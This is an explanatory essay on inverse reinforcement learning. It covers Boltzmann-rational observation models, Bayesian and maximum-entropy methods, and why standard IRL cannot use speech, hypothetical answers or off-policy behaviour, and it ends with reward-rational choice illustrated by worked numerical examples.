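# Learning human preferences from speech and off-policy behaviour: what inverse reinforcement learning lacks

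## What does inverse reinforcement learning learn from, and what does it leave out?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods that infer what a person wants from a record of what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which is a rule giving each state or action a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead infers the reward function from the behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

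The practical motive for inverse reinforcement learning was that reward functions are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, lane changes and many other factors. Both were competent drivers but did not believe they could write down the weights for these factors, whereas they could drive a car and have an algorithm learn from the demonstration.

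Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) nearly always learns from demonstrations, which are records of states and actions from a person performing the task. People also reveal their preferences when they complain, give instructions, grab the wheel, or say what they would do if the road were icy. Standard IRL uses none of this. The omission hardly matters for teaching a computer to park, but it matters a great deal to researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, because some of them have hoped to use IRL to learn human values in general.

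### The problem, with lunch as the example

A woman leaves her office at noon and walks to a corner, where she can turn left to a noodle bar or right to a park. In IRL, the places she can be are *states*, and turning left or right are *actions*. *Transitions* are the probabilities of ending up in each state after each action. A left turn usually takes her to the noodle bar, but roadworks occasionally send her back. Her *reward function* gives each state a number. The states, actions, transitions and reward function make up a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. Her *policy* is the rule that sets her action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

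An IRL learner knows the states, the actions and the transitions. It has a list of observed pairs $(s_1, a_1), (s_2, a_2), \dots$ and has to find the reward function $R$. Asking for a reward that makes her behaviour optimal is not enough, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. One way forward is to ask which reward functions are more probable than others, given what she did:

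$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

$P(R)$ is the prior, the learner's belief before seeing any data. The product is the likelihood, or *observation model*. Each term is the assumed probability of one piece of human data if $R$ were her reward function. Multiplying the terms is valid only if her policy stays the same from day to day and does not depend on what she did before. The transition probabilities drop out because they are the same for every candidate $R$.

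No learner can do without an observation model of some kind. Reward functions never appear directly in any data, as *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out, so every method has to assume something about how the data depend on them. The usual assumption in IRL is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*. They choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value times a constant β:

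$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large.

Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.50 to each of two hypotheses, that she prefers noodles and that she prefers the park. If she prefers noodles, turning left has value 1 and turning right has value 0. If she prefers the park, the values swap. With β = 2, she turns left with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$ if she prefers noodles and $1/8.39 \approx 0.12$ if she prefers the park. When she turns left, the learner weights each of these probabilities by 0.50 and rescales the results to sum to one, which raises its belief that she prefers noodles from 0.50 to about 0.88.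 Another left turn the next day would raise it to 0.98, and a right turn instead would return it to 0.50.

The same left turn would have moved the belief to 0.99 if β were 5, and would not have changed it if β were 0. How much the learner concludes from her lunch therefore depends on β, which describes how reliably she chooses. Unless the learner also estimates β, someone has to pick its value.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formula as the standard model. Economists arrived at it separately, and Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists assume that the woman always takes the option she likes best, and that her choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects her choice that day, such as a friend waiting in the park. Bayesian IRL treats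 the same randomness as error on her part. The math is the same for a single choice, but an economist would conclude that she had a reason for an unusual lunch, while Bayesian IRL would treat it as a mistake.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which the model helped to predict human actions or to learn from human demonstrations. These studies are decent support for using the model as a working approximation, but weaker support for it as an account of how people choose, because the formula allows only for random mistakes, which are rarer the more reward they lose. It can't represent a mistake that someone makes every time.

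### Two families of methods

Bayesian IRL infers a probability distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir introduced it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) because a typical record of behaviour contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In their example, the expert's action in one state leads by chance to any of three states, and a high reward at any of the three could reasonably explain the action. The prior can encode background knowledge, such as that most states have no reward and a few goal states have a high one. Because the resulting distribution has no simple formula, their algorithm samples from it by moving between neighbouring reward functions and spending more time where the probability is high. A system can then follow the best policy for the average of the reward functions, which Ramachandran and Amir prove minimises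 the expected loss. They tested the method on random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, with simulated experts that had either stopped learning early or planned only a limited number of steps ahead, and it came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The method can also learn from isolated state-action pairs.

Methods that match feature counts learn from the totals of features along a path instead of from single choices. They describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as "in the middle lane" or "touching another car", and assume that the reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the list of expected feature totals, with later steps counting for less. If a policy's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its value also lies within ε of the expert's for any weights of bounded size. Abbeel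 and Ng's *apprenticeship learning* uses this fact to perform about as well as the expert without finding the expert's true reward. But many policies can produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over whole paths that matches the totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. That makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its reward. Their method adjusts the weights until the model visits each kind of state as often as the people in the data did. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a later refinement of this idea the most popular formulation of IRL.

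The two families can assign different probabilities to the same routes. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first turn, a learner that applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while the maximum entropy learner gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues compared both models on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The maximum entropy model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The maximum entropy model's improvement was small, and the fastest-route result suggests that much of the drivers' behaviour comes from wanting to arrive quickly.

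Both families, however, learn from the same kind of data, namely states and actions in an environment whose workings the learner knows or can sample. Such data is plentiful where people's movements are recorded. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. To their knowledge, it is the largest published application of IRL. The learner found out how people trade traffic against distance, hills and scenery, but not why they were making the trips.

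### Utterances and off-policy behaviour

From here on, an *utterance* is anything a person says or writes that may bear on their preferences. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* distinguishes imperative, descriptive and evaluative utterances. The woman at the corner might ask a colleague to bring her something from the noodle bar (imperative), remark that the park has no shade (descriptive), or say that yesterday's lunch was a mistake (evaluative). An answer to a question also counts, as does a complaint addressed to nobody.

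*Off-policy behaviour* is human behaviour that does not come from the person carrying out the task in their usual way. For example, someone who wants to eat lunch in the park might pick it from two photographs, tug the sleeve of a colleague who is steering her towards the noodles, or set out for the park and find the gate locked, so that only a failed attempt is recorded. Off-policy behaviour also includes *counterfactual behaviour*, which is what a person would do in a situation that has not occurred, such as if the park had a roof. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes how researchers had already moved beyond demonstrations to comparisons, and then to the information people implicitly reveal when they push a robot away or switch it off.

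In standard reinforcement learning, "off-policy" means learning about one policy from data that another policy collected. Q-learning, the usual example, estimates the value of acting optimally while deliberately trying some inferior actions, because it cannot learn an action's value without taking it. Every data point is still an action in a state. By that definition, a log of somebody's ordinary drives to work becomes off-policy data as soon as an engineer uses it to train a different driving policy. In the sense used here, the log is a plain demonstration, and the driver seizing the wheel from the autopilot is off-policy. Usage varies even within writing on IRL. *Data for IRL*, a research summary from a Swiss summer programme on existential risk, applies the term to old data from people whose values may since have changed.

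### Why alignment researchers wanted more than demonstrations

In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans call it a promising route to learning human values, partly because so much data is readily available. Supervised learning needs people to label examples for each task, whereas IRL can potentially use any record of human behaviour. They mention Facebook's logs, with trillions of data points, along with YouTube videos, history books and literature. Novels and histories are especially appealing because they describe people in both imagined and actual situations, including ones that no experimenter could arrange. Steinhardt and Evans also argue that this data would be hard to use with the techniques of the time, because a film or a history book is not divided into states and actions.

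The other reason was coverage, since a demonstration shows what one person did in one place for a short time. If a camera at the corner records only the woman turning left, she may be going to the noodle bar or to the post office behind it. *Data for IRL* has a small grid example in which a fragment of a path is consistent with a reward in any of six states. The post makes a similar point about topics. Someone who watched people argue only about nuclear disarmament would learn something about how they value safety, but little about how they weigh it against personal freedom in a pandemic. These gaps matter because reward functions that explain behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Some of that ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data.

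Erik, a commenter on the post, was not convinced that dependence on context is a crucial obstacle. He thought the main difficulties were that people plan badly and know less than the AI, and he expected other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons between options, to work better than IRL anyway. This is one person's judgement, and he reported no experiment, but his doubts about IRL are still a reason to look beyond demonstrations.

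Researchers can learn somewhat more from demonstrations by varying the conditions in which they are given. The Bayesian formula accepts data from several environments, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) multiplies the likelihoods of demonstrations made under different transition probabilities. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a version in which the learner chooses the starting state of the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. But somebody still has to perform each demonstration. Nobody is going to demonstrate which possessions they would rescue from a burning house just to provide data, though most people could tell you in a sentence.

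Passive logs have coverage problems too. Steinhardt and Evans observe that many people hardly use computers, and that clicks are a poor guide to preferences about physical activities. Logs also tend to cover very many people for a short time each, but understanding a long-term plan requires following one person through it. Records that follow individuals for years mostly capture only on-screen activity, so they may show a student reading course notes every evening but miss the exam.

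### Is speech the richest source?

Speech can correct mistakes that a learner would make from behaviour alone, though this doesn't make it the best evidence in every case. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that decides this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time, so the record contains very little to correct it. If the person said on the first day, "I'm only doing this for the exam", that would correct the mistake.

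Abbeel and Ng held nearly the opposite view about driving. When teaching a young adult to drive, they write, it is much easier and more natural to demonstrate than to explain the reward function. They grant that the reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but this doesn't tell a learner when to change lanes. Theirs is an observation about teaching, as they did not measure spoken lessons against demonstrated ones. They do identify something that speech conveys badly, which is how much of one thing a person will give up for another. In the taxi study, for example, the model learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for every road segment on a route, besides the costs of particular turns and road types. A cab driver would be unlikely to volunteer that figure or recognise it.

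Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment can be read as support for both language and demonstration. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style, judged by eye. They described each style to readers in about a line of English. The instruction for the "nasty" style was "Hit as many other cars as possible", which any reader understands faster than they would by watching the two-minute demonstration. Another style kept to the right lane and left the road to avoid cars in it. That sentence conveys the whole idea, but only the demonstration shows how soon to swerve and how long to stay on the verge. In that demonstration the driver spent about 71% of the time in the right lane and 29% off the road, with later moments counting for slightly less, and the learned policy's figures were 74% and 26%.

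Speech is therefore not always the richest source. It tells us more about purposes and about situations that are absent or that nobody would want to stage, while action tells us more about exact trade-offs and about skills that people have but can't describe. How rich a source is also depends on who or what is learning from it. A person would learn far more about human life from books than from Facebook's logs, but Steinhardt and Evans judged the logs more promising for IRL than books and videos because a log already separates what was on the screen from what the user clicked. Similarly, the one-line descriptions of driving styles work for readers who already know what a car is and what it means to hit one, but Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had 15 numerical features and no way to take in a sentence.

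## Why can standard methods not read a sentence or a hypothetical choice?

Bayes' rule allows a learner to use any kind of data. A learner can update its belief from a remark, a shrug or a failed attempt, just as it does from a left turn, if it has a model of how probable each would be under each reward function. Standard IRL models only the probability of actions that a person took in known states. It has no observation model for the remark "the park has no shade" or for an answer to "what would you do if it rained?", so it learns nothing from them.

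### Recordings without states and actions

Even ordinary actions can be hard for IRL to use. When someone parks a car, a computer can log the car's position and the signals to the steering wheel and brake, and a simulator can supply the transition probabilities. The learner needs those probabilities because the value of each option, including those the driver passed up, depends on where it would lead. A YouTube video or a history book doesn't supply them and isn't divided into states and actions. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a video of two co-pilots flying a plane. The frames show only part of what is going on and often jump forward in time, and some of the actions are very small, such as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot.

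Steinhardt and Evans object to having a separate program recognise actions in the footage and pass a list of them to IRL, because the program would settle contentious questions about values before IRL started. For example, if someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, the program would have to decide whether the blow counts as an action, and therefore as evidence of what he values.

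The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over the *choice set*, the options from which the learner assumes the person chose. If the blow was a pure reflex, the pilot had only one option. Its probability is 1 whatever his values are, so the learner's belief about them should not change. If the program instead records a choice between hitting and not hitting, with the option he prefers worth 1 and the other 0, then at β = 2 its belief that he likes hitting people rises from 0.5 to 0.88. An IRL algorithm can't determine on its own which description is right, because it never observes the mental processes that connect the pilot's values to his behaviour.

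A learner can make the same kind of mistake even when no reflexes are involved. If it believes that someone could have done something that was impossible for them, it may conclude that they strongly prefer not to do it. Work on IRL often leaves open how to turn raw recordings into a list of human actions and where the list of available actions would come from.

States are also a problem, because people act on the situation they believe they are in. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people know the true state will infer that this person wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug widely known to be ineffective, perhaps because they believe it works, picked up the wrong pill or want the side effects. A third person keeps forgetting their passwords, and a learner watching the keyboard may conclude that they like resetting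 them. *Data for IRL* lists false beliefs that the learner doesn't know about among the things that make it impossible to learn human values from a dataset. Hearing the person say "Oh no, it's shut" would clear up the café case, but the learner has no way to use the remark.

Imitation learning, which copies a person's policy directly instead of inferring a reward function, also has to recognise what the person did. It has a further difficulty that IRL lacks, because a software agent would never do most of what people do in films and books. Even when the tasks are similar, Steinhardt and Evans expect the policy to be hard to transfer, for example from people driving in the 1930s to a self-driving car.

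### Adding sentences to the list of actions

If speaking changes nothing in the modelled world, IRL can't learn from speech by treating each sentence as another action, even with a perfect recording of every word. This can be shown in one line of algebra.

Let $m$ be a sentence that the person could say in state $s$. The value of saying it is the reward in the present state plus the value of whatever comes next:

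$$Q^*(s,m) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, m)\, V^*(s')$$

Here $T$ gives the transition probabilities, $V^*(s')$ is the total reward the person can expect from state $s'$ if they act as well as possible, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If words have no effect on the world, $T(s' \mid s, m)$ is the same for every sentence. Nothing on the right-hand side then depends on $m$, so all sentences have the same value, and a Boltzmann-rational speaker is equally likely to say any of them. This holds for every reward function, so the learner's belief doesn't depend on which sentence the person said.

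The woman at the corner, who prefers either noodles or the park, can now also say "I want noodles" or "I want the park". Nobody is listening, and stopping to speak delays her lunch, which reduces its value from 1 to 0.9. Each sentence has value 0.9 whichever lunch she prefers, since she can still go there afterwards. With β = 2, the probability that she says "I want noodles" is about 0.30 whichever she prefers. The learner therefore still gives noodles a probability of 0.50 after hearing her say it.

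Whether she speaks at all could be informative, for example if she would hurry more to one lunch than to the other. But the model also predicts this badly. If she has 1,000 sentences to choose from instead of two, the formula gives a 99.9% probability that she will stand at the corner talking, just because there are so many ways to do it.

A designer could let the reward function assign values to sentences. If a person said "I want noodles", the learner would then conclude that she enjoys saying it. The learner could not infer from this what she wants for lunch unless the prior linked enjoying the sentence to enjoying the food, and a designer who specifies that link has written an observation model for speech.

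### What a listener adds

Sentences start to carry information once the model includes somebody who responds to them. Suppose a guest can say "tea" or "coffee" to a host who is slightly hard of hearing. Saying "tea" brings tea with probability 0.9 and coffee with probability 0.1, and saying "coffee" does the reverse. To a guest who wants tea, tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, so saying "tea" has value 0.9 and saying "coffee" has value 0.1. With β = 3:

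$$P(\text{“tea”} \mid \text{wants tea}) = \frac{e^{3 \times 0.9}}{e^{3 \times 0.9} + e^{3 \times 0.1}} = \frac{14.88}{16.23} \approx 0.92$$

A guest who wants coffee says "tea" with probability 0.08. If a learner initially considered tea and coffee equally likely, hearing the guest say "tea" would make it about 92% confident that the guest wants tea.

All of that confidence comes from what the guest expects to happen after saying the word. If the host brought drinks at random and the guest knew it, the learner's belief that the guest wants tea would stay at 0.50. If the host brought the wrong drink nine times out of ten and the guest knew it, hearing "tea" would lower that belief to 0.08. The host's real habits matter only through the guest's beliefs about them. If the host were deaf and the guest had no idea, the learner's belief would still rise to 0.92.

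Somebody still has to supply the 0.9 and the 0.1, which encode the *grounding*, the mapping from a choice, such as a sentence, to the behaviour it stands for. A programmer can write the grounding by hand for two drinks, but nobody can do that for everything a person might say in English. The example also covers only requests. If the guest remarks that yesterday's tea was stewed, the host doesn't fetch anything, and the model assigns the remark the same value as any other sentence until it includes the host's beliefs and the guest's reasons for wanting to change them. Later models of speakers add these.

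### An early disagreement about using speech

Alignment researchers were already arguing about this in January 2016, in the comments on *Goal completion: the rocket equations*, a post by Stuart Armstrong. In the post, an AI has to fly a passenger along a line to a space station and stop there. Each turn it can change the rocket's speed by up to 3 units. The AI knows that it loses 1 point every turn, but doesn't know that it loses 10 points for a change of 2, which makes the passenger uncomfortable, or 1,000 for a change of 3, which kills the passenger. It also has recordings of people flying the route well, in which they never change speed by more than 1.

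In all of these recordings, the passenger stays alive and the dice in the windshield stay attached, although the dice would fly off if the rocket overshot the station. Armstrong asked whether an AI could work out that the passenger matters and the dice don't. He called the general task "goal completion", in which people state part of a goal and the AI infers the rest from their behaviour.

One commenter thought that this was hardly different from ordinary IRL. The commenter found it more natural to treat what people say as evidence than to give the AI an incomplete reward function as a hint. The AI could learn how utterances relate to goals, or its designers could assume that the person has a model of the AI and speaks to get something done. Under that assumption, an utterance is evidence about the person's goals in the same way as a path through the world. The tea example is a small version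 of this second proposal.

Armstrong agreed that this would be the right approach with extreme computing power, if the designers had grounded the evidence properly. For "lesser agents", he wanted to see what the partial goal could do. The commenter replied that the hint adds little information that IRL could not get in other ways, and none if IRL with language can be made to work, so Armstrong's worry had to be that IRL fails when the AI is weak. The commenter argued that somebody with that worry should show that modifying the algorithms in question improves their performance.

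The commenter was right that IRL can use speech in principle, and it was fair to ask for a practical comparison, since neither side reported an experiment. But much depends on whether IRL can be made to work with language. From the sentence "A change of 3 kills people, a change of 2 is only unpleasant", an AI could learn something that no amount of good flying shows, but only if someone has specified how likely people are to say it under each reward function. Armstrong's partial goal avoids that requirement because the programmers have already translated the sentence into numbers, so it is a usable shortcut for statements that people can translate by hand. In a follow-up post, *Goal completion: algorithm ideas*, Armstrong gives the example of telling an AI that we have decided to price human lives at $5.8 million. The AI would then treat people's mild inconsistencies about that price as noise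 instead of fitting its reward function to them.

### What goes wrong with averages

In the follow-up, Armstrong also worked out how Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning would handle a simplified rocket. The algorithm estimates the feature totals of the expert's policy by averaging over the recorded paths. Even with a complete list of features, it can't learn how much worse a change of 3 is than a change of 2, because the people in the recordings made neither. Armstrong suggests adding recordings from emergencies, such as a flight carrying desperately needed medical supplies, in which a good pilot would accept some discomfort but still not kill anyone.

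Next he ruled out changes of 3 and removed the feature for discomfort, which left the AI with features only for time and arrival. The AI now has no reason to avoid changes of 2, so its best route reaches the station three turns earlier than the human pilots do, and its averages no longer match theirs. If the algorithm may also consider the opposite of the goal it was given, it can restore the match by choosing at random between two policies at the start. One races to the station with an uncomfortable passenger, and the other drifts forever without docking. If each turn counts for 10% less than the one before, choosing the first policy about 73% of the time makes the averages match the human ones exactly, even though no human flew in either way.

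More demonstrations would not help here. Armstrong imagined a "cosmic wind" that starts each demonstration with the rocket at a random position and speed, but a mixture of this sort still matches the averages. The AI needs another feature, and he suggests, among other things, that it guess one and ask people whether it's any good. That would be sensible, but it requires an AI that can learn from the answer.

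Even with the right features, an algorithm can infer the wrong preferences if the recordings don't come from the person's normal policy. Suppose a driver is normally near the edge of the road 5% of the time. To teach a car how to get back into its lane, which ordinary driving rarely shows, an engineer repeatedly records the driver steering back from the edge. In these recordings, the driver is near the edge 60% of the time. An algorithm that treats them as normal driving will infer that the driver likes being near the edge.

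A stripped-down version of maximum entropy IRL shows the size of the error. Suppose that being near the edge is the only feature, with weight $w$, that a car steering at random would be there 20% of the time, and that we can ignore how one moment leads to the next. The learner adjusts $w$ until the predicted share of time near the edge, $p$, equals the share in the recordings:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.20}{0.80}\, e^{w}$$

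For ordinary driving, $p = 0.05$ gives $w \approx -1.6$, a clear dislike of edges. For the recoveries, $p = 0.60$ gives $w \approx +1.8$. If the engineer mixes both kinds of footage, $w$ becomes positive once recoveries make up more than about 27% of it.

If each recording is known to start at the edge, a feature-matching algorithm can avoid this error by comparing the driver with a policy that starts there too. That correction is not enough when an autopilot did some of the steering, because the totals then combine the driver's choices with the autopilot's.

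Bayesian IRL handles the recoveries without any correction. Its likelihood is the probability of an action *given the state*, so it uses the driver's choice to steer back, regardless of how the car got to the edge. Suppose steering back is worth 1 more than staying there to a driver who dislikes edges, and 1 less to a driver who likes them. With β = 2, a single recovery then raises the probability that the driver dislikes edges from 0.5 to 0.88. The other method inferred from the same footage that the driver likes edges. But if the engineer saves the clips in which the driver steers back and deletes the ones in which the driver carries on along the verge, Bayesian IRL will overestimate the dislike.

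### A choice that nobody made

Now the engineer asks the driver, in a kitchen, what they would do if the car slid towards the verge on an icy road. The driver says they would ease off the accelerator and not brake. How should Bayesian IRL use this answer?

One option is to enter the driver's answer as an observed action, with the icy road as the state and easing off as the action. This assumes that the driver would ease off, but in a real skid they might well stamp on the brake. The other option is to enter what actually happened, with the kitchen as the state and saying the sentence as the action. Saying the sentence doesn't move a car, so by the earlier derivation the learner gets no information from it. Bayesian IRL can deal with data from unusual states, but it has no term for the probability of an answer given the question and the reward function.

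A crude version of that term is easy to write. Suppose that there are only two possible actions, $a$ and its alternative, and that people's answers match what they would do with probability $q$:

$$P(\text{says } a \mid s, R) = q\,P(a \mid s, R) + (1-q)\,\bigl(1 - P(a \mid s, R)\bigr)$$

If seeing the action would have raised a belief from 0.50 to 0.88, hearing about it raises the belief to 0.73 when $q$ = 0.8 and leaves it at 0.50 when $q$ = 0.5. A better model would have to allow for drivers who want to sound sensible and drivers who picture a different road from the one the engineer meant. Finding $q$ is the harder problem. The engineer could compare answers with behaviour on a skid pan, but many of the hypothetical questions that interest alignment researchers have no comparable test.

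The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed setting $q$ to 1, which means believing what people say, in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), a post about IRL and its cooperative variant, in which the machine and the person work towards a reward that only the person knows. Christiano thought this amounts to giving up on the usual Bayesian approach, because it replaces a model of how preferences lead to utterances with an ad hoc rule for drawing conclusions from those utterances. Armstrong replied that assuming people are perfectly rational and fitting a reward function to whatever they do is perfectly Bayesian, and always produces a reward function that fits, albeit an over-complicated one. I think they differ over labels, since setting $q$ to 1 is itself an observation model, though a poor one.

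Warnings need their own model because the probability of a warning depends on what the speaker expects others to do as well as on what the speaker wants. Armstrong's follow-up considers adding examples of what *not* to do, and notes that every good demonstration already contains many of them, namely all the things the person could have done along the way but didn't. Armstrong argues that people give explicit warnings about actions that someone is likely to take and that are much worse than the other likely actions. They don't bother to warn a driver against doing 79.99 km/h instead of 80, because the difference is trivial, and they don't usually warn against crashing into the White House, because drivers are unlikely to do it. A warning also doesn't show how bad the action is, only that it is bad.

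### Which failures a better algorithm can fix

We can fix some of these failures by changing the algorithm and keeping the same data. Bayesian IRL, for example, draws the right conclusion from the clips in which the driver seemed to like edges. The strange mixture of racing and drifting came from an incomplete list of features, so a richer description of the reward can prevent it. Transition probabilities are also less of an obstacle when the learner can try things out in the environment or a simulator, although that doesn't help with a history book.

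Changing the algorithm does not help with the sentence that nobody hears, the answer in the kitchen or the pilot's reflex, because in these cases the framework itself is incomplete. It defines the data as actions in states and assumes that someone knows what the actions and the alternatives were. In the 2016 discussion, Christiano called specifying an observation model "very difficult" and said that IRL seems to take one as given. He added that people who work on IRL believe they will be able to build good enough models.

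The tea example gives some support to that optimism, since it needed only the ordinary Boltzmann formula and a description of the host. But it worked because we stipulated what the guest wanted to achieve by speaking and what they believed about the host. A designer needs such assumptions for real people too, and more transcripts don't supply them unless the designer already has some idea of why people say what they say.

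## Can every kind of human behaviour be read as a choice?

Jeon and colleagues proposed a single template, *reward-rational choice*, that designers could use instead of writing a separate observation model for every kind of remark, shove and failed attempt. It treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody ever listed them. It assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. Someone who switches off a robot, for example, could have let it carry on. A pair of shoes lined up by the front door also reflects a choice, because someone could have left them in a heap.

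The designer supplies the choice set $C$ and the grounding $\psi$, which maps each option to a path (a sequence of states and actions) or to a probability distribution over paths. The probability that the person picks option $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[R(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[R(\xi)]\right)}$$

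where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward along the path $\xi$. This is the Boltzmann formula again, except that an option is now worth the average reward of the behaviour it stands for.

With that change, a learner can use sentences as evidence of preferences. When the woman at the corner said "I want noodles", the standard learner's belief stayed at 0.50. Suppose instead that $\psi$ maps "I want noodles" to a trip to the noodle bar and "I want the park" to a trip to the park. If she prefers noodles, the first sentence is worth 1 and the second 0. With β = 2, hearing "I want noodles" then raises the learner's belief to 0.88, as seeing her turn left did. She still doesn't need a listener, because the designer has only assumed that she picks her words as though somebody would act on them.

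### Choice sets and groundings

Jeon and colleagues worked out $C$ and $\psi$ for many kinds of feedback that earlier researchers had studied separately, including these six:

| Behaviour | Choice set $C$ | Grounding $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have demonstrated | The path itself |
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
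| Switching the robot off | Switch off, or do nothing | For "off", the path so far and then standing still; for "do nothing", the planned path |
| The state a room was left in | Every state the room could be in | All the past paths that end in that state, with equal probability |
| Instruction | Every instruction that suits the task | All the paths that fit the instruction, with equal probability |

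Some of these groundings rely heavily on interpretation. A push moves a robot arm at only one moment, but the grounding spreads the change along the rest of the path, on the assumption that the person wanted a different route and not a single kink. To learn from the state of a room, the learner has to infer what people did earlier. For example, if a carpet next to a paved path is spotless, people have probably been walking around it.

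An instruction such as "Do not go into the water" allows many paths, including one where the robot never moves. But someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. The formula accounts for this because its denominator includes the other instructions the person could have given. Asking why a speaker chose these words over the alternatives is called *pragmatic inference*, and Jeon and colleagues show that their model of instructions is equivalent to a standard model of pragmatic inference.

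Some earlier methods needed adjusting to fit the formalism. For example, experiments had shown that people praise or scold a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations, so their feedback is not simply a number that the robot can add up as reward. In the formalism, scolding therefore stands for the path the person expected, which the robot may never have seen.

### The standard model of comparisons

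If $C$ contains just two paths with total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $e^{\beta R_1}$ gives

$$P(\text{picks path 1}) = \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_1 - R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, now the usual model for learning rewards from comparisons, including people's judgements of which of two chatbot answers is better. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so a person chooses between paths worth 5 and 4 just as they would between paths worth 1 and 0. To get a unique answer, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) therefore assumes that the learner already knows the reward of one reference action.

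When β is very large, the formula becomes a set of inequalities, each requiring the chosen option to be at least as good as an alternative. A comparison supplies one inequality, while a demonstration supplies one for every other path the person could have taken from the same starting point. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these inequalities to compare kinds of feedback in simulation. Five demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than five comparisons, five corrections or five emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down most, because they can also rank paths that start in different places.

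Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by supposing we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount ε. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the formula gives the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further information. Each ε corresponds to one value of β. The derivation is a good reason to use the formula when we know nothing else about someone's mistakes, but a much weaker one when we know more, for example that shoppers tend to overlook products in dull packaging.

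### Combining a demonstration and a switch-off

Because every kind of feedback now yields a probability, a learner can combine them by multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a gardener wants a robot to carry clippings to the compost heap, and the robot can take a gravel path or go straight through a flowerbed. The learner gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the gardener cares about the flowers and that the gardener cares only about speed. Taking the gravel path is worth 1 under both hypotheses. Crossing the flowerbed is worth −1 if the gardener cares about the flowers and 2 if the gardener cares only about speed. Standing still is worth 0.

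The gardener demonstrates the job by wheeling a barrow along the gravel path. Later the robot heads for the flowerbed, and the gardener switches it off. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

| What the gardener does | If they care about the flowers | If they care only about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the gravel path | $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{-1}) \approx 0.88$ | $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{2}) \approx 0.27$ |
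| Switches the robot off | $e^{0}/(e^{0}+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ | $e^{0}/(e^{0}+e^{2}) \approx 0.12$ |
| Both (the product) | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The demonstration alone would raise the learner's belief that the gardener cares about the flowers from 0.50 to 0.77, and the switch-off alone would raise it to 0.86. Together they raise it to 0.95.

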